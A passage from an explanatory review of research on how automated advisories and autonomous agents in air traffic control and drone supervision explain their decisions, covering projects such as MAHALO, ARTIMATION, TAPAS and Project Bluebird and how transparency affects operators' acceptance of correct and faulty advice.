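Possible explanations are that controllers are inconsistent, that they distrust advice from a machine, or that they could not see from the display what the advisory was for. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested all three in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, with five experienced Swedish controllers and nine trainees. When they told the experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a human colleague, the controllers rated the human source slightly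 higher in a questionnaire but did not treat its advice differently in the simulation.

Inconsistency looks more likely. Ten of the 14 controllers solved the conflict the same way all four times under a loose definition of "the same way", but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. In his thesis, Westin found that controllers were consistent about broad choices, such as whether to pass one aircraft in front of or behind another, but not about the direction of the turn or the exact heading. A replay has to specify all of these, so a controller may agree with the strategy but disagree with the details.

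The trainees tested the third explanation with two versions of the solution space diagram. One showed the safe headings only at the aircraft's current speed, so the trainees had to scroll to see those at other speeds. The second showed the red zones for every speed at once, as triangles whose shape also indicated where the other aircraft was. The trainees understood the version with triangles better. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* reports that they accepted their own solutions more often than a colleague's, as in the original experiment, but finds no significant effect of conformance.

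The triangles also led the trainees to use speed changes more often, alone or combined with a turn, presumably because they could now see that these would work. The replayed advisories came from sessions with the simpler diagram, so they may no longer have matched what the trainees wanted. Conformance and transparency are hard to study separately because a display that shows more options can change which one people prefer.

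Westin also warns that conformance can raise people's trust in a system regardless of how well the system performs. If a controller habitually leaves too small a gap between aircraft, a machine that imitates the habit will seem sensible to that controller and will repeat the mistake.

### The heat map and the storyboard

Researchers on another European project, ARTIMATION, tried to show how a program had arrived at its answer. Their program was a genetic algorithm, which starts with many sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best, and changes and combines them over many rounds. It scores each set by how long aircraft would be in conflict, how far they would fly and how many turns they would make. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, compared three ways of displaying the result:

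- **Black box:** the chosen paths, the smallest distance between the aircraft, and the instructions to give them, in order.
- **Heat map:** the same solution over a map of the paths that the algorithm had explored, with green where aircraft could safely go and red where they would conflict.
- **Storyboard:** a sequence of pictures showing the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the last moment at which the controller could still act.

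Eleven experienced controllers, most of them instructors, and ten students near the end of their training took part in the tests, which ran from July to October 2022, according to CORDIS. They watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied a proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew the solution they would use. Afterwards they answered questions about the display.

Participants found the black box easier to understand than the storyboard and more acceptable than either alternative. The experienced controllers accounted for most of the difference in acceptability. In interviews, all 11 of them preferred the black box, mainly because it was simple and let them decide faster. Six students would use the black box in future, three the heat map and one the storyboard. The display made no significant difference to either group's reported trust in the solutions.

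The experienced controllers complained that the heat map could hide important information on the radar screen, and that the storyboard could hold their attention for so long that they lost track of other traffic. They also objected that the algorithm tended to move as few aircraft as possible, whereas they sometimes moved several so that no single flight had a long delay. They compared each proposal with their own solution and expected the machine's to be better before they would switch. Students were more willing to treat the two solutions as equally good, and more often doubted their own when the machine's was different. This might lead them to correct a mistake or to abandon a good solution.

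The brain recordings seemed to differ from the interviews. An index that the researchers associate with attraction or aversion was higher in experienced controllers when they looked at the storyboard than at the black box. Hurter and colleagues suggest that familiarity may have biased the controllers' stated preference for the black box. This is possible, but the difference in the index was not statistically significant (p = 0.088), and a controller's considered opinion about whether a display is usable at work seems more relevant than a first reaction to it.

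Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out when controllers must decide quickly, and using them in training, in testing and after the event. This matches what the controllers told them. However, the participants solved one conflict at a time and had at least half a minute to look at the answer, so the experiment did not include the heavy workload that leaves little time for explanations. The researchers also measured work performance only by asking whether the tool would make people faster or more accurate. ARTIMATION therefore shows which display controllers preferred, but not which one made them better at separating aircraft.

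### Tables of conflicts and outcomes

A third European project, TAPAS, gave controllers no explanation of its algorithm. Valle, Lema and colleagues, in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, describe a program that predicted conflicts up to ten minutes ahead and had learned from a year of traffic around Barcelona how to resolve them. One table listed the aircraft in conflict, their altitudes, the time until their closest point of approach and which separation minimum they would breach, with red bars showing severity. A second table ranked possible instructions by how likely they were to solve the problem.

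Spanish controllers used the system for three days in a simulator, in two sectors of high-altitude airspace near Madrid. They understood the tables quickly and thought the information was sufficient, though they would have removed some of it. They wanted to know which aircraft were involved, how long they had, how close the aircraft would come, the best solution and when the aircraft could return to its original route. They preferred to see one solution by default rather than a ranked list. They also tended to accept solutions that solved the conflict, even if they would not have chosen them.

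Valle and colleagues conclude that seeing a solution's effect in advance does more for trust than an explanation of how the program found it. They did not test this directly, because every controller had the tables and nobody worked with a fuller explanation or with none. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that funded the project, is less dismissive of explanations. Its *TAPAS* says controllers need a deeper understanding of an AI's solutions than people in jobs that are not safety-critical. The two statements are compatible if controllers gain that understanding in training, where Valle and colleagues think detailed explanations belong.

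TAPAS also tested a tool for people who plan traffic the day before. These planners have far more time than controllers, so their reactions help test whether controllers reject explanations only because they are short of time. The tool delayed flights to prevent overcrowded sectors and explained its choices with decision trees, diagrams of the conditions that led to each delay. The planners considered the explanations appropriate but sometimes obscure, and thought that in normal work they would not consult the record of how the algorithm reached its answer. They preferred to see totals, such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected, and to be able to trace these back to individual flights. They already relied on a program called CASA to allocate delays without knowing how it worked, because its results were good.

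So time pressure is only part of the reason. People who have used a program for years may have better evidence about it than any explanation could give them, but that experience does not help anyone decide whether to trust a new program. In CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, the project's coordinator, José Manuel Cordero, says that some explanations become too complex to add value, and users then "simply have to trust the underlying logic". A controller in that position could just as reasonably refuse to use the program.

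### Why the three projects reached different conclusions

The MAHALO, ARTIMATION and TAPAS teams all wrote about transparency, but they showed controllers different things.

| Project | What controllers could see | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAHALO | Safe headings and speeds, target separation | Three amounts of information | No reliable benefit, with a negative trend |
| ARTIMATION | Solution and distances, explored paths, or a step-by-step story | Three displays | Experienced controllers preferred the solution alone |
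| TAPAS | Conflicts, closest approach, ranked instructions | None | Controllers found the tables sufficient |

The findings of ARTIMATION and TAPAS agree more than their conclusions suggest. ARTIMATION's "black box" showed the instructions and the smallest distance between aircraft, which is much of what TAPAS presented as transparency. Controllers in both projects liked this information, but those in ARTIMATION were unenthusiastic about seeing the algorithm's search. This fits Zou and Borst's survey, whose participants preferred operational to engineering information.

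MAHALO is harder to reconcile with TAPAS. The TAPAS controllers in Madrid asked for the predicted separation, but MAHALO's controllers did not respond better to advisories when they received it. However, TAPAS assessed whether the information was useful, whereas MAHALO measured how people responded to the advice. Information can be useful and still reduce agreement, for example when the target separation shows a controller that an advisory leaves a smaller gap than they like.

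*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), based on the MAHALO and ARTIMATION projects, recommends transparency for work without time pressure. It also reports that controllers rejected some valid solutions simply because these did not match their own strategy. Little may be lost if the controller's own solution is nearly as good and the controller can carry it out without working out what the machine's solution was meant to do.

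### Hawk and Falcon

Project Bluebird has studied agents that control simulated traffic themselves. The project is a partnership between the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider. It has built several agents, including one called Mallard, and has assessed agents in ways similar to how human controllers are examined. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) discusses only two of the project's agents.

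The first system, Hawk, follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. The second, Falcon, searches for the best plan for many aircraft at once. It starts with an efficient path for an aircraft entering the sector, finds the aircraft in the way, then finds the aircraft that affect those, and so on. It then optimises all their paths together.

Controllers thought aloud as they watched the agents work. For any selected aircraft, the display highlighted the "relevant" traffic, meaning the aircraft that the agent treated as restricting its options. It also drew the paths Falcon planned. Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next instruction, so controllers had to infer its strategy from a list of its past instructions.

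In one case, controllers could tell from the highlighted aircraft that Hawk was being too cautious and which judgement was at fault. Hawk treated two aircraft as a potential conflict because the one behind was faster, but a controller objected that the catch-up speed was 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that speed, the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes, so aircraft 10 nautical miles apart (an illustrative figure) would take 25 minutes to reach the 5-mile minimum.

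In another case, the controllers could not see why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that they thought could return to its own route. Showing the relevant traffic explains an instruction only if traffic is the reason for it. If nothing relevant is nearby, the controller learns that the reason is something else, perhaps a badly written rule, and would have to look at Hawk's decision logic to find it.

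Falcon's display showed more of what a controller might want to know, including the agent's intended next action for every aircraft. The controllers saw the benefit of this, but one called it "a lot to interpret". The display is hard to interpret partly because Falcon optimises many paths together, so the reason for turning one aircraft may involve a second aircraft that has to avoid a third. A display that showed only the nearest aircraft would be easier to read but could leave out the real reason.

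Understanding the agents didn't always make the controllers trust them. The controllers frequently judged the agents' work to be below professional standards, and one controller described becoming more negative each time an agent repeated a failure. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be safe and comprehensible and still lose controllers' trust if it doesn't control traffic the way they think it should. The distrust may be justified, since an agent that gives unnecessary instructions creates extra work for pilots even if it never lets two aircraft come too close. It may also reflect a preference for familiar methods, as with some of the disagreements in MAHALO.

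These findings are preliminary and qualitative. Procter and colleagues quote what controllers said but do not report how many took part, how often they identified an error correctly, or what they would have understood without the highlighting. The controllers were also watching rather than controlling traffic. The study is good evidence that such a display can help an expert diagnose a mistake, but it does not show how often this would happen during a busy shift.

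### Whether acceptance is the right measure

How often controllers accept a tool's advice is a poor measure of whether its explanations help, because a good explanation should make people reject bad advice. Acceptance still matters, though. A tool that controllers always reject saves no time and may waste some, because they still have to read its advice. Controllers are also experts, so if they keep rejecting a program's solutions, there may well be something wrong with the solutions.

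Suppose a program gives 100 advisories, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. The numbers are illustrative.

| Display | Good advisories accepted | Bad advisories accepted | Total accepted | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 81 | 9 | 90 | 18 |
| Informative explanation | 85 | 3 | 88 | 8 |
| Persuasive explanation | 89 | 10 | 99 | 11 |

The informative explanation lowers acceptance slightly but cuts wrong decisions by more than half. The persuasive explanation produces the highest acceptance, but controllers who see it accept every bad advisory. The total number of wrong decisions understates the harm of the persuasive explanation because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. A controller who rejects good advice usually has another safe solution, while one who accepts bad advice may put two aircraft on converging paths.

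After MAHALO, Westin and colleagues similarly argued that transparency should help controllers decide whether a solution suits the situation, and that better understanding need not increase agreement. If controllers reject 24 per cent of their own solutions, as in MUFASA, a program could imitate them perfectly and still have only 76 per cent of its advice accepted. An acceptance rate somewhat below 100 per cent is therefore normal and doesn't show that a program needs a better explanation.

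MAHALO can't show whether its more transparent displays helped controllers reject bad advice, because it included no deliberately bad advisories. The optimised model always aimed for well over 5 nautical miles of separation, so a controller who changed its advice was usually replacing one safe solution with another. The mission-planning experiment by Mercado and colleagues did include bad advice, and fuller displays helped people reject it.

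TAPAS came closest to testing this with controllers. In some runs, the program carried out its own instructions until it malfunctioned, and the controllers noticed every time and took over. Valle and colleagues point out that well-trained people could be expected to do so, and many of the controllers feared that they would lose the skill after years of only monitoring. All of them had the same tables, so the trials can't show whether the tables helped. A repeat of MAHALO with a few unsafe advisories among the good ones could show whether the controllers who disagreed with the machine more often were also better at catching its mistakes.

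## How much explanation can pilots and drone supervisors use?

A controller who dislikes a machine's advice can usually use another solution. A supervisor of several drones has less freedom, because all the drones keep acting while the supervisor reads about one of them. Unlike MAHALO, experiments on drone supervision have also included machine errors, so they can show whether explanations help people catch those errors.

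### Drones that all explain themselves at once

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) reports tests of explanations in DroneResponse, a system that sends several drones to search for people in an emergency. Each drone chooses its own actions while a person supervises and can step in. If a drone recognises mist, rain or snow, it flies lower and slower so its camera can still pick people out. If it detects a person, it stops searching and follows them.

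The first version of the display showed the name of the event, such as mist, beside the drone on the map. A separate box described how the drone was responding, why, and how its speed and height would change. The boxes appeared automatically because a supervisor has little time to ask for them during a search. Twenty-six students from a course on drone software watched recordings of simulated missions and wrote down what they thought was happening. When several events happened at once, 83 per cent of the students could not understand or check them all.

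Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then made four changes. They combined the event and the drone's response in one short label on the map, so a supervisor could read that a drone had found mist and was flying lower. They put the video frames used for the decision inside the explanation box, where the supervisor could check them without searching the screen. They showed this box only when the drone's confidence in its decision fell below a threshold, and otherwise coloured the border of the drone's status panel. For emergencies, they added a blinking icon and a message that the drone needed manual control.

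They tried the new display on 78 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and on seven people with experience of flying or developing drones. Each recording lasted about 90 seconds and stopped after a drone had explained itself, so that viewers could describe the situation. The experts watched all five recordings and the crowd workers watched one each, with these results for the crowd workers:

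| Events in the recording | Understood every drone's action | Correct answers about the situation | Median workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone mistook an object for a person | 87.5% | 23% | 66 |
| A drone correctly recognised mist | 100% | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| One drone found a person, another wrongly reported mist (short labels) | 64% | 39.5% | 86 |
| One drone found a person, another wrongly reported mist (full explanations) | 48% | 32% | 84.5 |
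| One drone changed its route, another needed manual control | 70% | 49% | 74 |

Short labels did better than full explanations, 64 per cent against 48, but the small groups make this advantage less certain. The 78 people were spread over five recordings, about 16 per group on average, so a gap of 16 percentage points amounts to two or three people. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang report no significance test. The experts also did better with short labels. Six of the seven followed both drones with the short labels, while with the full explanations five found the person in the video but were unsure about the other event.

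Short labels did not make the work feel easier. Both displays produced much higher workload scores than a single event did, so the number of things happening at once probably mattered more than the length of the text. The crowd workers' most common complaint was that everything happened too fast. On average, viewers correctly reported about four details, however many events there were, so Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest limiting explanations to four critical pieces of information. A trained supervisor might manage more, since these viewers watched an unfamiliar display for a minute and a half.

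The blinking request for help worked better. Six of the seven experts noticed it and said they would have taken control. It called for one action, and they didn't have to judge whether the drone's reason was good.

A year earlier, Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) argued in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* that supervisors need a rationale for every decision a drone makes. The later results don't quite contradict this, because a drone can record all its reasons while the screen shows very few of them. In the 2020 design, the software stores a rationale with each decision and can turn it into an explanation when somebody asks.

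### When a drone is confidently wrong

A display that explains only uncertain decisions saves attention, but it works only if the software's confidence tends to be low when the software is wrong. In the recording with short labels, both drones' confidence was high, so neither gave a full explanation, even though one had reported mist that wasn't there. Only two of the seven experts noticed the mistake. Over 80 per cent of the crowd workers checked a drone's video, or wanted to, when it alone reported an event, but only about 20 per cent looked at both videos when two drones reported a person and mist together.

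People also tended to believe a lone drone when it was wrong. Five of the seven experts accepted its mistaken identification of an object on the ground as a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the drones' mistakes, a form of over-reliance known as automation bias. Their experiment can't show this, because every recording contained some explanation. Viewers might have trusted the drone just as much if it had begun to follow the object without explaining why.

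*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes a more direct test of the effect of reporting a program's confidence. The researchers asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with at most 25 seconds per choice. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time. For about half the students, it also reported whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told these students, correctly, that "highly" meant a 90 per cent chance of being right and "somewhat" meant 60 per cent.

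| Program's confidence | Recommendations per 100 missions | Wrong | Share of wrong ones that students rejected | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 50 | 20 | 74% | about 5 |
| Highly confident | 50 | 5 | 64% | about 2 |

On these figures, a display that gave full explanations only for the less confident half would cover 20 of the 25 mistakes. That is a worthwhile trade-off for a busy supervisor. The students were worse at catching mistakes in the more confident half, but it contained only five.

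Leaving out the full explanation for highly confident recommendations depends on the confidence figures being right. If those recommendations had been wrong 15 times per 100 missions instead of 5, and students had still rejected 64 per cent of the wrong ones, they would have accepted about five mistakes instead of two. A drone's image-recognition software could easily be this overconfident in a kind of fog that was missing from its training data. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that supervisors reduce a drone's autonomy in such weather, which is sensible because it doesn't rely on the drone's own estimate of its confidence.

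Showing the confidence level made no overall difference to the students' accuracy. They accepted more good advice when the program's confidence was high and rejected more bad advice when it was not, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the program's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

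Confidence also leaves out how much a mistake would matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the medical drone has to land early, and its software is 98 per cent confident that a field is empty and 70 per cent confident in its wind estimate. If the display explained only judgements below 90 per cent confidence, it would explain the wind estimate and not the field, although a 2 per cent chance of landing on somebody is the bigger worry. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend that designers rank explanations by both uncertainty and consequences. The best explanation for the field would be a picture of it, which a supervisor can check in a second or two.

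### Choosing between two plans

In the best-known experiments on planning for several uncrewed vehicles, a program recommends Plan A and offers Plan B as the alternative. The experimenters know which plan is right, so they can separately count how often participants accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

Mercado and colleagues described one of these in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plans, the second added the program's reasoning, and the third also added uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. In three of the eight missions, the program was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions.

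Participants accepted about 76 per cent of the good advice with the basic display. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that this rose to 87 per cent when the display included reasoning and 89 per cent when it also included uncertainty. Uncertainty helped more with rejecting bad advice than with accepting good advice, according to the National Academies' figures, perhaps because people who read a statement about fog know which part of the plan to check. Response times and workload did not increase.

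In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues studied a similar program that helped people defend a base with a team of different vehicles. Tatasciore and colleagues summarise the result as more accurate decisions with no increase in decision time or workload. In earlier work by the same group, all the displays gave the program's reasoning, the fuller ones added predicted outcomes, and the fullest also showed uncertainty. People accepted good advice most often with the fullest display, but Bhaskara notes that the researchers gave no statistics on whether the difference was reliable. In *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017), Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues also warned that showing uncertainty might lower trust and make the display seem harder to use.

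Bhaskara and colleagues found the opposite in 2021. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people in that study who had a more transparent display rejected less of the bad advice and were worse at telling good advice from bad.

In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, every student worked with two displays. The simpler one showed how heavily the program weighted travel time, fuel and the chance that others would discover the vehicle. The fuller one added graphs of the program's calculations, including which conditions it had taken into account and how they changed the result. Among students who saw no confidence level, the fuller display raised correct acceptances from 85 to 91 per cent, but correct rejections only from 72 to 73 per cent. With the fuller display, decisions took 10.7 seconds instead of 11.9, and students rated their workload slightly lower.

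Per 100 missions, students with the fuller display accepted about 68 of the 75 good recommendations instead of 64, but they still accepted about 7 of the 25 bad ones. The second result is disappointing because the fuller display showed the program's mistakes. If the program had overlooked the rain, for example, the graph had no rain symbol, and a student could have noticed this by comparing the graph with the map.

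Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell two kinds of case apart, separates the two effects of the display. Let H be the share of good advice that people accept and F the share of bad advice that they accept. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that people are better at telling good advice from bad. A more negative c means that they are more inclined to accept advice of either kind. For the simpler display, H = 0.85 and F = 0.28, so

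d′ = 1.04 − (−0.58) = 1.62 and c = −½ (1.04 − 0.58) = −0.23

For the fuller display, H = 0.91 and F = 0.27, which gives d′ = 1.95 and c = −0.36. (The averages of the individual students' scores differ slightly but show the same changes.) Students became both better at judging the advice and more inclined to agree with it. Both changes raised their acceptance of good advice, but the two had opposite effects on their acceptance of bad advice and nearly cancelled out.

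It is harder to say why Mercado's participants became better at rejecting bad advice when these students did not. Mercado's participants may have expected the program to be wrong more often, since it was wrong in three of eight missions (37.5 per cent), compared with 25 per cent here. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023) in which people were told in advance how reliable a program was. A fuller display helped them reject bad advice from a less reliable program but not from a more reliable one, perhaps because they didn't look closely at the display when using the more reliable program.

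If this is right, it is a problem for aviation. A program would have to be right far more than 75 per cent of the time before anyone let it plan drone flights near an airport. Its mistakes would be rare, so supervisors would have the least reason to study its explanations. The experiments don't test programs nearly that reliable, because a student would need thousands of missions to see enough mistakes.

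### Diversions for six airliners

NASA's experiment on diversions is closer to real flying because its participants were airline pilots, most with more than 10,000 hours of experience. Sadler and colleagues asked them to play a ground operator who supports airliners with reduced crews. In each of six scenarios, the pilot had to find new airports for six aircraft under time pressure. The program compared runways within 200 nautical miles on factors such as weather, runway length, crosswind and the number of people living under the approach path.

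All three displays showed the recommended runway and basic facts about it. The second added the probability of landing at the first attempt, and the third added both that probability and the reasons for it. The best available airport offered at least an 80 per cent chance for half the aircraft, and between 40 and 65 per cent for the others.

| Pilots' behaviour | Recommendation only | With probability | With probability and reasons |
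|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at other options, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Looked at other options, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

The pilots used the probability to decide where to spend their time. They looked for alternatives about half as often when the program reported a good chance of landing, and as often as before when it reported a poor one. This is a sensible way to handle six aircraft at once. Adding the reasons made almost no further difference to what they did.

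The pilots also checked the program's sources less often with the fuller displays, opening the airport weather or approach charts 28 to 44 per cent of the time, compared with 62 to 65 per cent with the recommendation alone. Checking less saves effort if the probability is right, but if it is 95 per cent because of an old weather report, pilots will probably give that flight the least attention. The search drones had the same problem, because they gave no full explanation when they made a mistake with high confidence.

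Sadler and colleagues found that pilots' agreement with the program was high with every display. Their summary says that pilots agreed more when the program explained more, but the effect was not statistically significant. Pilots followed the recommendations significantly less often when the risk was high. They seem to have believed the program's estimate of the risk without believing that it had found the best airport.

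In interviews afterwards, pilots most often asked for fewer menus. Many wanted the weather and the approach charts to appear automatically beside the recommendation, which would have made it easier to check. One pilot proposed what he considered a better method for choosing an airport, but it was effectively the method the program already used. He evidently hadn't learned how the program worked from the reasons on the screen.

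### Better decisions and higher trust

Bhaskara reviewed the first five experiments in 2017 and found that explaining a program's reasoning generally improved people's decisions, but the fullest display wasn't always the best. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, a program recommended new routes for a convoy. Giving a reason, such as dense fog, made decisions marginally better. Adding the age of the fog report didn't improve them further, perhaps because people weren't sure how to interpret it. Selkowitz and colleagues found that showing reasons and predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but not when the display also showed uncertainty.

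Later reviews are more positive. Tatasciore and colleagues cite Bhaskara and colleagues (2020), van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) and Sargent and colleagues (2023) for the conclusion that transparency can accompany more accurate decisions without slower responses or a higher workload. The search-drone study doesn't fit this pattern well, perhaps because its task was different. Students choosing between two plans get one recommendation at a time and can look at the whole display before they answer, whereas a supervisor of four drones can't choose when the next explanation will arrive.

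The benefit may also depend on how much of the job the machine does. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant control. Transparency helped people when the automation controlled individual components, but not when it took over whole procedures and had its own displays. An autonomous drone is more like the second kind, which is a reason not to expect too much from the planning experiments.

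"More accurate decisions" can also mean little more than increased agreement with a program that is usually right. If the program is right with probability p, someone who accepts everything is right with probability p too. Someone who accepts 91 per cent of good advice and rejects 73 per cent of bad advice, like the students with the fuller display, is right with probability

0.91p + 0.73(1 − p)

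Judging each recommendation and accepting all of them are equally accurate when the program is right with probability p = 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.09) ≈ 0.89. If the program were right more often than that and people kept accepting and rejecting recommendations at the same rates, they would make more correct choices by accepting everything without reading the explanations. A display could then raise accuracy just by persuading people to stop evaluating the recommendations.

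Supervisors still shouldn't accept all advice, since accepting bad advice is usually worse than rejecting good advice. Researchers should report acceptances and rejections separately, because an average score hides the mistakes that matter most in aviation.

Higher trust is even less informative. Students who saw no confidence level rated their trust in the program at 2.58 out of 5 with the fuller display and 2.29 without it, but they caught almost the same number of its mistakes either way. The effect on trust also varies between experiments. According to Bhaskara, Mercado's participants trusted the program more only when they saw its uncertainties. In the two studies described in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), trust rose with transparency, but adding uncertainty didn't raise it further.

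To tell a persuasive explanation from a useful one, researchers could attach equally fluent explanations to good and bad advice. If people accept more of both, they are responding to the wording rather than the quality of the advice. A useful explanation has to include something people can check, like a picture of the field or the list of conditions the program took into account. People also have to look at it, as the missing rain symbols showed.

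### Explaining before and after the flight

Some manoeuvres leave no time for an explanation. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls it level and pulls up. It acts only at the last moment so that it doesn't interfere with pilots who are flying low on purpose, and it must also work when the pilot is unconscious. Pilots therefore have to learn beforehand when the system will act, and can only study why it acted afterwards.

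In *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022) propose spreading explanations in this way for slower systems too. They were working on a program that recommends how to stop hostile drones. It ranked the possible responses but didn't show its operator why a response was unavailable, and it could sometimes act on its own under conditions the operator didn't understand. They argue that people under a high workload have little attention left for such explanations and are unlikely to remember them.

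Their plan has four stages, which would look something like this for the medical drone:

- **Training:** the supervisor learns that the drone takes the fastest route that keeps the minimum separation, and that it locates aircraft from their ADS-B broadcasts.
- **Briefing:** before the flight, the supervisor learns which runway is in use, how long the drone can hover today, and what it will do if a pilot abandons a landing.
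- **Flight:** the display shows that the drone is holding and can wait another 73 seconds.
- **Debriefing:** the supervisor replays the encounter and sees the detour that the software rejected.

A supervisor who has been through the first two stages can work out most of the reason for a hover from a very short message. They would also notice more quickly if the drone did something unexpected. Barber and colleagues would also let people choose how much explanation they see at each stage. They acknowledge the risk that someone who already trusts the system too much may reduce the explanations.

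Barber and colleagues have designed an experiment to find out which stages of explanation matter. One group would get explanations at all four stages, another would get none, and each of the remaining four groups would miss a different stage. If debriefings are important, for example, the group without them should fall behind the fully informed group as the missions go on. The flight stage is the hardest to test, because supervisors can't do their job without some of the information that explains a drone's behaviour, such as its current task. The researchers therefore suggest varying only the information about how the system reaches its decisions.

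The 2022 paper gives no results, so the main evidence for moving explanations out of the flight is still that people have trouble using them during it. The researchers on ARTIMATION and TAPAS made similar recommendations for controllers. People also can't learn everything beforehand, since a briefing can't cover a motor that fails on the way.

Telling people afterwards who was right isn't enough either. In Tatasciore and colleagues' study, students were told after every mission whether the program's recommendation and their own choice had been correct. Across 200 missions, they still accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice. A good debriefing would also show them where the program had gone wrong and how they could have spotted the error, which this feedback didn't do.

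Training could also give supervisors practice with mistakes they would otherwise almost never see. If a drone's software makes one serious mistake in 10,000 flights (an illustrative figure), a supervisor might work for years without seeing one, but a simulator can present twenty in an afternoon. The instructor would have to make clear that mistakes are much rarer in real flights, because supervisors who expect one on every other flight will spend their first weeks rejecting good advice.

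## How can reasons be extracted from the system that made the decision?

A debriefing can teach a supervisor why a drone made a mistake only if the explanation is faithful. A program that follows rules can provide a faithful explanation by recording the rules it used. A neural network has no list of rules to record, so somebody has to infer its reasons from its behaviour or internal calculations, and may get them wrong.

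### From a log of rules to a sentence

When the medical drone's software checks a rule, it can record the values it used and the result. The log for a hover might look like this (the rules and values are illustrative):

| Rule | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If a landing aircraft will pass within 2,000 m, hover | 1,580 m | Hover |
| If the battery cannot cover the route, land at the nearest site | Range 10,000 m, route 8,000 m | Does not apply |
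| If hovering and the aircraft has passed, continue | Not yet passed | Keep hovering |

A simple template can turn this into an explanation by stating the action, the condition that triggered it, and the condition that will end it, as in "Hovering because a landing aircraft would pass within 2,000 m. Will continue when it has passed." *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) describes the same technique for logical rules about aircraft encounters. Each symbol is matched with a fragment of English, and the fragments are joined in the order of the formula to give sentences such as "at some point, advisory is active and pilot is responding".

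The explanation is faithful because the software writes the log as it makes the decision and the template adds nothing. If the aircraft's reported position is out of date, though, the explanation will still match the decision but give the wrong distance. The log should also include the rules that didn't apply, because people often ask why a system did not do something. Without the second row, nobody could tell whether the software had checked the battery.

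Some programs store their goals as well. In the belief-desire-intention design, which dates from the 1990s, an agent keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and which plan it has committed to. The medical drone's goals would be "deliver the samples" and "keep clear of crewed aircraft", and its current plan would be "hover until the aircraft has passed". A controller could use these records to see the plan, and a resident could use them to see the goal.

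TCAS, the collision warning system in airliners, is a rule-based system whose advisories can be explained in this way. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified account of how it chooses one. TCAS calculates what would happen if the pilot began a standard climb or descent after five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. It then selects the gentlest instruction in that direction that provides enough separation. In the paper's example, the aircraft need 400 feet of separation and descending is better. Levelling off would not provide enough, but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would, so TCAS selects that rate rather than 2,500 feet per minute.

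The real system has many more rules, and Katz and colleagues point out that changing one can have hard-to-predict effects on collision risk and the number of alerts. Engineers can therefore explain every advisory TCAS has issued and still not know how it would behave after a small change to its rules.

### A planner that keeps its own history

Mallard, one of the agents from Britain's Project Bluebird, combines rules with planning. Kent, De Ath and colleagues designed it for airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes, each with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles away on each side (*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, 2026).

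Mallard builds its plans from units that each have a trigger, an action and a condition that shows the action is complete. An instruction to return to the original route might have the trigger "the two aircraft have passed each other" instead of a fixed time, so if the wind delays one of them, the instruction comes later too. Mallard's plan includes the next instruction and its trigger, whereas controllers had to infer the strategy of Hawk, the simpler Bluebird agent, from its past instructions.

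Imagine two aircraft flying towards each other at the same altitude on the same route. Mallard handles them as follows:

1. It simulates the sector for up to an hour ahead, with variations in wind and pilots' response times. It also checks what would happen if it lost radio contact and the aircraft had no new instructions for 15 minutes.
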